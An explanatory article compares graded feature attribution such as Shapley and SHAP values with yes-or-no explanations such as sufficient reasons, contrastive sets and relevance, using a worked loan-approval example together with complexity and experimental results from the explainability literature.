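# Graded and Yes-or-No Feature Importance in Explanations of Learned Models

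## What does it mean to say that a feature mattered to a prediction?

Feature importance is how much one input of a learned model matters to what the model predicts. A model is a function, fitted to data by a computer, that takes a list of inputs and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a decision. Each input variable is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. An instance is the particular list of input values whose prediction someone wants to understand. An explainer is a method that takes the model, usually with an instance, and returns which features mattered or how much. People need explainers because they cannot follow most modern models directly. A neural network, for example, may hold millions of fitted numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

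Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Some explainers answer only the first half by returning a set of the features that mattered, which researchers call feature selection. Others return a number for every feature, which is feature attribution. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 existing methods into one framework and described the sets as "coarse attributions that assign binary rather than real-valued importance". That describes the format fairly, but the two formats also support different claims. A set can come with a guarantee that a list of scores can't include, for instance that the values of the features in the set are enough to determine the prediction. Only scores can show that income contributed more to the prediction than a guarantor did.

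### A small loan model

Suppose a lender decides on loans with four features, each of which is 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

- x1: the applicant has a stable income
- x2: the applicant has a good credit history
- x3: the applicant has a guarantor
- x4: the applicant's postcode lies in a certain district

The lender approves when x1 holds and at least one of x2 and x3 holds, so f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where 1 means approval. The form also includes the postcode, which the rule does not use. Among applicants, the four features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 16 combinations are equally common. The lender approves 6 of them, or 3/8.

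Applicant A has all four features and gets the loan. Applicant B lacks only the stable income and does not.

A selection method could explain A's approval with the set {x1, x2}, since a stable income and a good credit history guarantee approval whatever the other two values are. It could equally well return {x1, x3}. The best-known attribution method gives the four features scores of 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. These scores depend on what is being explained and how a feature's absence is defined.

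### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one instance, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all the data. The two can differ for the same feature. Flipping the credit history changes the decision for four of the 16 possible applicants, the ones with a stable income and no guarantor, so credit history clearly matters to the model as a whole. Applicant A is not one of the four, because A has a guarantor and is approved either way. Flipping the income changes the decision for 12 of the 16, including both A and B.

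Permutation importance, a common global method, measures how much a model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the instances. This measure is an average over many instances, so it may be badly wrong about how much the feature mattered to any one prediction.

### The model or the world

The loan model ignores postcodes, but studying the model alone cannot show whether people in some postcodes repay their loans more often. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish two goals in studying a model. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, perhaps to check it against the law, and may care about its output even on unrealistic inputs. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the process that produced the data. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that much of the controversy over importance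 measures comes from confusing these goals. They add that, without further assumptions, the scientist learns only about associations, not causes.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can matter. The feature may be associated with the outcome, add information beyond the other features, improve predictions, change the fitted function, or have a causal effect. These can coincide in simple settings, but they often don't when features depend on one another, so a feature can matter in one sense but not in another.

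### What happens when a feature is absent

Most explainers of both kinds compare the model with a feature to the model without it. But an ordinary model cannot run without one of its inputs. The lender's rule, for example, produces an error if x1 has no value. So the designer of an explainer has to decide how to handle the missing value. Covert and colleagues found many methods in use. Some replace the value with zero, a default such as a grey pixel, a blurred patch of image, or values drawn from other instances, while others train a new model without the feature. They argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since a mountain is still visible in a blurred photograph.

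The value function, written v(S), records the designer's decision. For any set S of features, v(S) is what the model does when only the features in S are known or held fixed. Sarpong and Commey list three standard versions:

- The single-reference version fills in the missing features from one fixed instance, such as all zeros.
- The marginal version draws the missing features from the population at large and averages the model's outputs.
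- The conditional version also averages, but only over the values that go with the known ones, so that v(S) is the expected output given the features in S.

The marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent. When features are dependent, marginal replacement can run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which was not an input, scored zero under the marginal version but received credit under the conditional one because it correlates with features that the model does use.

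"True to the Model or True to the Data?" finds uses for both the marginal and the conditional versions. In one experiment, a model was trained on real loan data to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by score, and the top-ranked ones were set to their average values one after another. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, because a conditional ranking can include inputs that the model does not use, and changing those has no effect on the prediction. The marginal version is therefore better for an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did. The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, so a biologist looking for genes worth testing may prefer it.

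Neither version represents causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. On a 13-degree day, the marginal version yields the same explanation in autumn and in winter, though 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. The paper proposes a value function that gives the model's average output if someone actively set the known features and the other features changed as a result. The season then gets credit for its effect on the temperature, but the analyst must supply some knowledge of the causal relations.

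In the loan model the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions give the same v(S). For applicant A, whose features all equal 1, v(S) is the share of applicants with the features in S who get the loan:

| Known features S | v(S) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | the lender approves 6 of 16 applicants |
| x1 | 3/4 | approval fails only if x2 and x3 are both 0 |
| x2 | 1/2 | everything turns on x1 |
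| x3 | 1/2 | everything turns on x1 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 | everything still turns on x1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | approval is certain |
| x1, x3 | 1 | approval is certain |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | approval is certain |

Adding x4 to any of these sets leaves the value where it was.

### From the value function to a score

The table holds the answer to every question of the form "what if only these were known?", but with d features it has 2 to the power d entries. For 30 features that is over a billion. An attribution method condenses it to one number per feature, and the most widely used way of doing so is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each feature with the change in v at the moment it arrives. Then average that credit over all possible orders. In a formula,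 with N the set of all n features:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known.

For applicant A, x4 adds nothing wherever it comes, so its score is 0 and the six orders of the other three features are enough:

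| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

Each row adds up to 5/8, and so do the averages: 11/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 0 = 5/8. This total is the output for this applicant, 1, minus the average output, 3/8. The property that the scores add up to this difference is called efficiency. For applicant B, whose output is 0, it requires the scores to add up to −3/8. By symmetry, x2 and x3 get the same score because they add the same amount to every set. By the dummy property, x4 gets 0 because it never adds anything. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these three properties and additivity, which requires that the scores for a sum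 of two value functions be the sums of the separate scores.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this rule to the conditional version of v(S) and named the results SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. Applicant A's SHAP values are 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

The uniqueness result holds for a given v(S) but doesn't determine which v(S) to use. Suppose an analyst replaces missing features with 0 instead of averaging over the population. The baseline is then an applicant with 0 for every feature, whom the lender refuses, and the same averaging over orders gives scores of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. Income now has four times the score of credit history instead of five and a half times, although the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey's conclusion from their survey, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method",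 applies even to a rule with three conditions.

### Importance and influence

A SHAP score depends on the applicant's own feature value as well as on the model, which distinguishes it from an older idea of importance. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) reserves "importance" for how much changing a feature can move the output, and uses "influence" for how much the feature's actual value moved it, and in which direction, compared with a baseline.

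A simple linear model shows the difference between importance and influence. Let credit score = 300 + 4 × income, with income in thousands and an average income of 40. The importance of income is its weight, 4, for every applicant. Its influence is 4 × (income − 40), which is also its Shapley value. Influence is +100 for an applicant who earns 65, −60 for one who earns 25, and 0 for one who earns exactly 40. It would still be wrong to tell the applicant who earns 40 that income does not matter to the score.

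Främling's example is a student's average grade, in which each course's importance is the number of credits it carries. Influence enters the calculation only when someone adds a comparison group, and a course can then count for or against the student. For the same reason, he doubts the common practice of averaging the absolute values of SHAP scores over a dataset and calling the result global importance.

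For nonlinear models, Främling measures a feature's importance in context. The method varies that feature while holding the others at the instance's values, then divides the resulting range of outputs by the range that all the features together can produce. For applicant A this gives 1 for income and 0 for every other feature, because A would still get the loan after losing either the credit history or the guarantor alone. Applicant B gets the same four importance values, although the influence of income is positive for A and negative for B.

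On this measure A's credit history scores no higher than the postcode, whereas its SHAP value is 1/12. The difference comes from the "or" in the lender's rule. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates a feature's effect on its own from its effect in the presence of the others. Knowing only A's credit history raises the chance of approval from 3/8 to 1/2, an effect of 1/8. When the other features are already known, its effect is 0, and Oh calls such a feature redundant. Income has an effect of 3/8 alone and 1/2 in context, so Oh classes it as amplified. In both cases the SHAP value lies between the two effects, and neither can be worked out from it. Features with similar SHAP values often act differently outside toy examples too. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels from Oh's method.

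## Why do many explainers give each feature a yes-or-no role?

A SHAP value of 1/12 doesn't show whether applicant A needed the good credit history to get the loan, or whether that history and the stable income would together have been enough. Both questions have yes-or-no answers. Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic and automated proof to explain models, think an explanation should answer them and come with a guarantee. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) complains that the popular explainers offer no guarantee. He mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one, and considers such explanations useless in practice.

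### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Let a be the instance and f the model, so that f(a) is the prediction to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features do:

for every input x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(a)

The set of all features always passes this test, so sufficiency alone does not make a set a good explanation. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any one feature is removed. In the table of v(S) for applicant A, the sufficient sets are those with value 1. Applicant A's approval has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Sufficient reasons are also called "abductive explanations" or "PI-explanations", where PI stands for "prime implicant" (Ji and Darwiche, 2023, *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*).

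A contrastive set explains why the model did not make some other decision. It is a minimal set Y of features whose change can alter the prediction while everything else stays as it was:

there is an input x with xᵢ = aᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(a)

Minimal means that no smaller part of Y has this property. Applicant A's contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}, because A would lose the loan by losing either the income or both the credit history and the guarantor.

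The word "can" matters when features have more than two values. In an example from Ji and Darwiche, a classifier labels a patient, Susan, as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55, overweight and has blood type A. Her weight and blood type form a contrastive set because changing them to normal weight and type AB would reverse the decision, even though changing them to underweight and type B would not.

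Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could alter the prediction by changing the features in the contrastive set while leaving the whole sufficient reason in place, which is impossible. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. For applicant A, the contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}, and their minimal hitting sets are the two sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The minimal hitting sets of those sufficient reasons are in turn {x1} and {x2, x3}. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faults in systems.

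### Finding one sufficient reason

With many features, nobody can test every set. But a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains features, so if removing one feature makes a set insufficient, removing others as well can't make it sufficient again. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, note that checking whether a sufficient set is minimal therefore takes only one test for each feature in the set.

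*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) sets out the usual deletion algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free one feature and search for a counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the instance on every feature still fixed but gets a different prediction.
3. If there is no counterexample, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
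4. Repeat with the next feature until every feature has had its turn.

The features that remain fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. For applicant A, the run might go like this:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4 | applicant B | keep x1 |
| x2 | x1, x3, x4 | none | drop x2 |
| x3 | x1, x4 | an applicant with only x1 and x4 | keep x3 |
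| x4 | x1, x3 | none | drop x4 |

The result is {x1, x3}. If the algorithm had freed x3 before x2, the result would have been {x1, x2}. The credit history and the guarantor have the same role in the lender's rule, so only the order of the steps determines which one A hears about.

The algorithm also has to free features in turn. For applicant A, freeing either x2 or x3 alone is safe, but freeing both is not. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason a program cannot test all the features separately and discard every one that passes.

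### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

Considering all the sufficient reasons together removes the dependence on order. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it is in every sufficient reason, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. For applicant A, income is necessary, the credit history and the guarantor are relevant but not necessary, and the postcode is irrelevant. These roles apply only to the prediction being explained. Applicant B's refusal has only one sufficient reason, {x1}, so the credit history and the guarantor are irrelevant to it.

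The vocabulary comes from research on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025) imagine a sailor who arrives for the usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. Either a calm or a storm would have cancelled it. The minimal explanations are "Wednesday and calm" and "Wednesday and storm", which have the same structure as A's two reasons. The paper calls a hypothesis a facet if it is relevant but not necessary, so A's credit history and guarantor are both facets.

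Necessity is easy to test. A feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient, meaning that changing that feature alone can alter the prediction. If the feature has only a few possible values, a program can check this by running the model once for each value. For applicant A, only income is necessary, which matches the result from Främling's contextual importance.

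Relevance covers what that test misses. By the hitting-set result, a feature is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive set. So if the postcode is irrelevant to a refusal, no minimal change that would have reversed the refusal involves the postcode. Huang and colleagues give sensitive features as one motive for asking whether a feature is relevant, and an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know this.

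### One counterexample is enough

A claim of sufficiency covers every possible input, so a single input can refute it. If the lender told applicant A that the income was enough, an applicant with an income but neither a credit history nor a guarantor would disprove it. If the lender said that the credit history and the guarantor were enough, applicant B would disprove that. Anyone who can run the model can check such a counterexample. A SHAP value of 11/24 is an average over feature orders and over the population, so no single applicant can refute it. A critic would have to repeat the calculation with the same v(S).

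For contrastive sets, however, one input is enough to prove that a change can alter the prediction, while refuting the claim requires ruling out every input that the change allows.

Marques-Silva's loan example is a counterexample of this sort, but it counts only against an explanation that someone presents as sufficient. SHAP values come with no guarantee of sufficiency, so if an applicant's SHAP values also suit an approved application, that does not show an error in the method.

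The definitions also let every feature vary freely, so a counterexample may be a person who could not exist. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that excluding impossible inputs creates other difficulties. In one of their examples, a model uses only the first feature, and the second feature can be 0 only when the first is 0. When both are 0, the second feature alone becomes a sufficient reason, although the model does not use it. The conditional version of v(S) has the same weakness. Cooper and Amgoud show that the number of such superfluous reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. They propose rejecting any reason whose cases all fall under a broader reason, but this makes the reasons harder to compute.

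### Short explanations

A yes-or-no explanation can leave features out, which makes it shorter than a list of scores. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that once every candidate explanation is guaranteed to be sufficient, only size is left to compare: "A smaller explanation is strictly better, provided it remains sufficient." A short list also suits the statements of reasons that some laws require lenders to give.

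The deletion algorithm does not always find the shortest explanation. It stops at a minimal set, one that cannot lose any feature without becoming insufficient, and another minimal set may be smaller. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two features form a sufficient reason although a third is enough on its own. One way to find the smallest explanation is to collect the contrastive sets and compute their smallest hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this problem is hard in theory but that modern optimisation software can often solve it, frequently faster than searching directly for the smallest reason.

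Choosing the smallest sufficient set of features can mislead when sufficiency is judged only on the data at hand. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, discuss the FOCUS algorithm, which picks the smallest set of features that determines the label for every training example. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would pick only the social security number, since no two patients share one. A model trained on that feature would be useless for new patients.

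### The inheritance from feature selection

FOCUS comes from feature selection, a much older line of work than formal explainability. In feature selection, a modeller decides which variables a model should receive, so each variable is either included or excluded. John and colleagues describe a procedure called backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal most improves the model's performance, or harms it least. The deletion algorithm also removes features one at a time, but it relies on proof instead of measured performance. John and colleagues found that the main benefit of selection was smaller models. On data about credit-card applications, a procedure that added features one at a time reduced a decision tree from 44 nodes to 16 and slightly improved its accuracy.

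The same researchers found the existing definitions of relevance too coarse and proposed two degrees of relevance. Kohavi and John (1997) developed these further in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. Their standard is the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier given the full distribution of the data. Y denotes the label, and Sᵢ denotes all the features other than Xᵢ.

- Xᵢ is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier worse. Formally, P(Y | Xᵢ, Sᵢ) ≠ P(Y | Sᵢ) for some combination of values that can occur.
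- Xᵢ is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds with some subset of Sᵢ in place of Sᵢ.
- Xᵢ is irrelevant if it is neither.

Kohavi and John illustrate strong relevance, weak relevance, and irrelevance with five binary features. The label is 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1, X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

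Strong relevance differs from logical necessity, and weak relevance differs from being in only some of the sufficient reasons. In the loan model, if the label is the lender's decision, then x1, x2 and x3 are all strongly relevant, because each affects the decision for some applicants and no other feature duplicates it. Yet x2 is not necessary to A's approval. If the form gains a fifth field, x5, which is always the opposite of x2, then both x2 and x5 are weakly relevant, because each makes the other redundant. But the lender's rule still does not use x5, so x5 is irrelevant to every decision as long as the features may vary freely in the test of sufficiency.

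The two notions differ in what makes a feature dispensable. Weak relevance comes from duplication in the data, so it cannot occur when the features are independent. A's credit history is dispensable because the rule contains an "or", regardless of the data. The logical roles can be proved from the model, but strong and weak relevance depend on an unknown distribution and so require statistical tests.

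Even in feature selection, a feature's relevance does not determine whether to keep it. Kohavi and John give the example of the rule (X1 AND X2) OR X3, with all combinations equally likely, and a learner that can only join features with "and". All three features are relevant, but the learner does best with X3 alone, at 87.5% accuracy. Conversely, a feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant by every definition, yet a simple linear classifier may need it to set its threshold.

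### The cost of deciding relevance

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. Problems in P have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The class Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and most researchers expect its hardest problems to be harder than any in NP.

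Even testing whether a set is sufficient is hard in general, because a program has to show that no counterexample exists. The test is easy for some models, such as the lender's rule, which is monotonic: gaining a feature never turns an approval into a denial. To test {x1, x2} for applicant A, a program can set the other features to 0 and run the model once.

Deciding relevance adds a search over sets. To show that A's credit history is relevant, someone must find a sufficient set that stops being sufficient without it, such as {x1, x2}. To show that the postcode is irrelevant, they must rule out every such set. Huang and colleagues collect and extend the known results:

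| Kind of model | Deciding whether a feature is relevant |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | in P |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | in NP |
| Monotonic classifiers | in NP and NP-hard |
| d-DNNF circuits (a restricted form of logical formula) | in NP and NP-hard |
| Decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | in Σ₂ᴾ |

An entry that gives only a complexity class is an upper limit, and Huang and colleagues leave some of the matching lower limits open. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all the contrastive sets of a decision tree's prediction in polynomial time. Relevance is therefore easy to decide for decision trees, because the program can then look for the feature in those sets. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports that relevance is also easy to decide for a model written as a truth table, but such a table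 has a row for every possible input.

These are worst cases, and Marques-Silva warns against reading "NP-hard" as "hopeless". Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Experiments by Huang and colleagues support his point for some models. On 11 circuits with between 183 and 513 features, deciding whether one feature was relevant took less than 25 seconds on average, although the slowest case took almost 16 minutes. On five monotonic neural networks, the averages were between 1 and 9 seconds.

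The answers were quick to compute but not always very informative. For each circuit, 85 to 100% of the randomly chosen features were relevant, so the label separated few features from the rest. For the monotonic networks, the range was 35 to 74%.

### How far exact methods reach

Ordinary neural networks are much harder. Each step of the deletion algorithm requires a query to a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of the network for every input in some region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that a single query can establish that a set of features is sufficient, but finding a minimal sufficient set takes many. For an image, this can take one query per pixel.

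FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, reduces the number of exact queries. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another class, then frees at once a batch of pixels whose combined limits are too small to change the prediction. The limits become tighter with fewer pixels left to consider, and the method repeats the process. An exact verifier can then test the remaining pixels.

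Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on four small networks that recognise handwritten digits or road signs. On one road-sign network, VERIX+ took 185 seconds per image and returned 338 pixels on average. FAME's approximate stage returned 322 pixels in about 7 seconds, and adding the exact stage raised the time to 138 seconds but removed no more pixels. With both stages, FAME gave smaller explanations than VERIX+ on three of the networks and larger ones on the fourth. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, an image network that is small by current standards but deeper than the other four, and on which purely exact methods are intractable.

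At this scale, the sets are no longer short and the guarantee is limited. The digit images have 784 pixels, and the sets that FAME found for them contained between 114 and 224 on average, which is too many to read as a list. Some researchers therefore accept probably sufficient sets, which preserve the prediction with high probability instead of always. The guarantee in these experiments also covered only images that look almost the same as the original, because each pixel outside the set could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the road signs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

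Other methods handle larger networks by testing less. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for a small set of pixels that keeps the classification when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. Their approximate algorithms need no access to the inside of the network and take about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. But a set that passes with one kind of mask may fail when the other pixels take different values. In one of their examples, a patch of a photograph was enough for the network to recognise a ladybug, but restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a newt. A logically sufficient set cannot fail this way, because it keeps the classification for every value the other pixels could take.

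## What does a yes-or-no role leave out?

A feature's role shows whether it can help guarantee a prediction, but not how much it contributes. This omission matters little in the lender's rule, because the credit history and the guarantor work exactly the same way. Small changes to the model make it matter much more.

### Unequal weights

Suppose the lender switches to a points system. A stable income earns 3 points, and a good credit history, a guarantor, savings and a long tenancy earn 1 point each. Approval takes 4 points. An applicant with all five features has 7 points. Income plus any one other feature guarantees approval, and so do the other four features together. All five features are therefore relevant, but none is necessary.

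Shapley values separate them. The single reference is an applicant with none of the features. In each ordering, the feature that first brings the total to 4 or more gets the credit. Income does this unless it is added first or last, so its score is 3/5. The other features share the remaining 2/5 equally and get 1/10 each, so income scores six times as high as the guarantor even though they have the same role.

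Some methods for finding sufficient sets compute such weights along the way and then discard them. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study neural networks whose output is a sum of parts, each depending on one feature or a small group. Their method bounds how much each part could lower the score if its features changed. When every part has only one feature, a set guarantees an approval exactly when the possible losses from the features outside it add up to no more than the applicant's margin. The applicant with 7 points has a margin of 3, so the lender could ignore either the income or any three of the other features. The finished explanation lists the features that remain but omits the losses used to choose them, which were 3 for income and 1 for each other feature.

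### Many small contributions

Now suppose that a model has eleven yes-or-no features and outputs whichever value the majority of them have. If all eleven are yes, any six of them guarantee the output, which gives 462 sufficient reasons. Each feature is in 252 of these, so all eleven are relevant and none is necessary. Someone who sees only one reason sees six features and may conclude that the other five did not matter, although they are interchangeable with the six.

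The labels also change abruptly as the majority shrinks. When seven features vote yes, each of them is relevant but not necessary. When six do, each vote has the same weight as before, but all six features are now necessary because losing any one would reverse the result. If the reference is an input on which every feature votes no, the Shapley value of a yes vote rises more gradually, from 1/11 when eleven features vote yes to 1/7 when seven do and 1/6 when six do.

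### Numerical outputs need a tolerance

A set is sufficient if it guarantees the same prediction. For a loan decision the meaning of "same" is clear, but few people would care whether an interest rate stayed the same to the last decimal place. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, therefore count two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ:

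|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ δ

The analyst has to choose δ, and the choice can change every label. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) simply sets it to 1/2 in its running example. Suppose a lender charges 12% interest, less 5 points for a stable income, 2 for a good credit history and 1 for a guarantor. Applicant A has all three and pays 4%. A set of features is sufficient if the discounts for features outside it total at most δ.

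| Tolerance (points) | Sufficient reasons | Income | Credit history | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {income, history, guarantor} | necessary | necessary | necessary |
| 1 | {income, history} | necessary | necessary | irrelevant |
| 2 | {income, history}, {income, guarantor} | necessary | relevant | relevant |
| 3 | {income} | necessary | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 5 | {income}, {history, guarantor} | relevant | relevant | relevant |
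| 8 | the empty set | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

As the tolerance loosens, features can drop out and return, rather than disappearing one after another from the weakest up. The guarantor drops out at a tolerance of 1, returns at 2, drops out at 3 and returns at 5. The SHAP values are calculated without a tolerance. For A they are −2.5, −1 and −0.5 points, measured from the average rate of 8%.

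Many classifiers also compute a number before they return a class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the class, so it may cover both near-certain and borderline cases. In its example, a model assigns flowers with negative scores to the species *Iris setosa*. One flower scores −5, which corresponds to a 0.7% probability that it belongs to another species. A score of −0.1 would give the same class, but a 47.5% probability of another species. The paper proposes computing the model's lowest confidence across all the inputs that a reason covers, and letting the user set a minimum. In experiments on boosted trees, ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance itself. Meeting a higher minimum made the explanations only modestly longer.

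### Range, direction and steepness

A sufficient reason fixes each of its features at the instance's exact value. If a lender approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 and the applicant earns 65,000, the reason is "income = 65,000". The applicant can't tell from it that 31,000 would have been enough. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each exact value with a range that cannot be widened without allowing a different decision, which here is "income of at least 30,000".

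With several features, more than one set of ranges may qualify. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the ends of each range directly, one feature at a time, and keeps the ranges it has already found. Suppose income and savings must add up to at least 100,000 and an applicant has 65,000 of each. Widening the income range first gives an income of at least 35,000 and savings of at least 65,000, while widening the savings range first gives an income of at least 65,000 and savings of at least 35,000.

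Ranges still don't show whether a feature raised or lowered a numerical output. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of an applicant whose interest rate is 8%. Two conditions mattered: a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, which the applicant meets, and a credit history of at least 10 years, which the applicant does not. A set would list the two conditions side by side. Koriche and colleagues instead give them weights of −0.03 and −0.11, and code a condition as +1 if it holds and −1 if it does not:

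(−0.03)(+1) + (−0.11)(−1) = −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08

The low debt takes 3 points off the rate, and the short credit history adds 11.

In general, a probabilistic linear explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero. The weighted sum for the instance x must equal the model's output, so w·x = f(x). The best such list has the lowest relevance error, which is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over random inputs z with w·z = w·x. The error is small if the model gives similar outputs for x and for inputs with the same weighted sum.

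A linear explanation extends the idea of a set of features. It covers every input that the set of features with nonzero weights would cover, because an input that agrees with the instance on all of those features has the same weighted sum. It covers more inputs if weights can offset each other. For example, if two conditions have equal weights and the applicant meets only the first, someone who meets only the second but otherwise matches the applicant has the same sum.

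The weights do not predict what would happen if the applicant changed, because the formula has to match the model only at this instance. If the applicant in the example had a long credit history, the same formula would give a rate of −14%. The contributions add up to the whole rate, whereas SHAP values add up to the rate's difference from the average.

Finding the best weights is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise a simpler quantity, the fidelity error, which measures how far the weighted sum is from the model's output on sampled inputs. They prove the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where a larger σ means the samples lie closer to the instance. With two features (k = 2), the factor is 4 if the samples come evenly from all possible inputs, and it approaches 1 as they move closer to the instance. In their experiments, the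 method had a lower relevance error than LIME, a popular explainer that also fits a linear function around an instance. LIME's functions did not match the model's output at the instance.

### Cutting scores into a set

Many analysts start with scores and turn them into a set of features. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, describe two common rules. One, top-k, keeps the k features with the largest scores, and the other adds features from the largest score down until they make up a fixed share of the total. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, instead counts a feature as important if its share is at least 1.2 times 1/N, the share each of N features would have if all were equally important. Massi writes that the 20% margin is not the result of any optimisation and leaves the effect of changing it to future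 work.

The three rules can disagree about the same scores. Here they are applied to six invented scores that add up to 1, which makes Massi's threshold 0.20:

| Feature | Score | Top 3 | 80% of the total | 1.2 times the uniform share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | in | in | in |
| Debt | 0.21 | in | in | in |
| Credit history | 0.15 | in | in | out |
| Savings | 0.13 | out | in | out |
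| Job tenure | 0.10 | out | out | out |
| Age | 0.07 | out | out | out |

The credit history and the savings change status even though their scores stay the same. Massi's threshold also depends on how many features the model has. If the lender adds four fields that the model ignores, each with a score of 0, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the credit history and the savings both now count as important.

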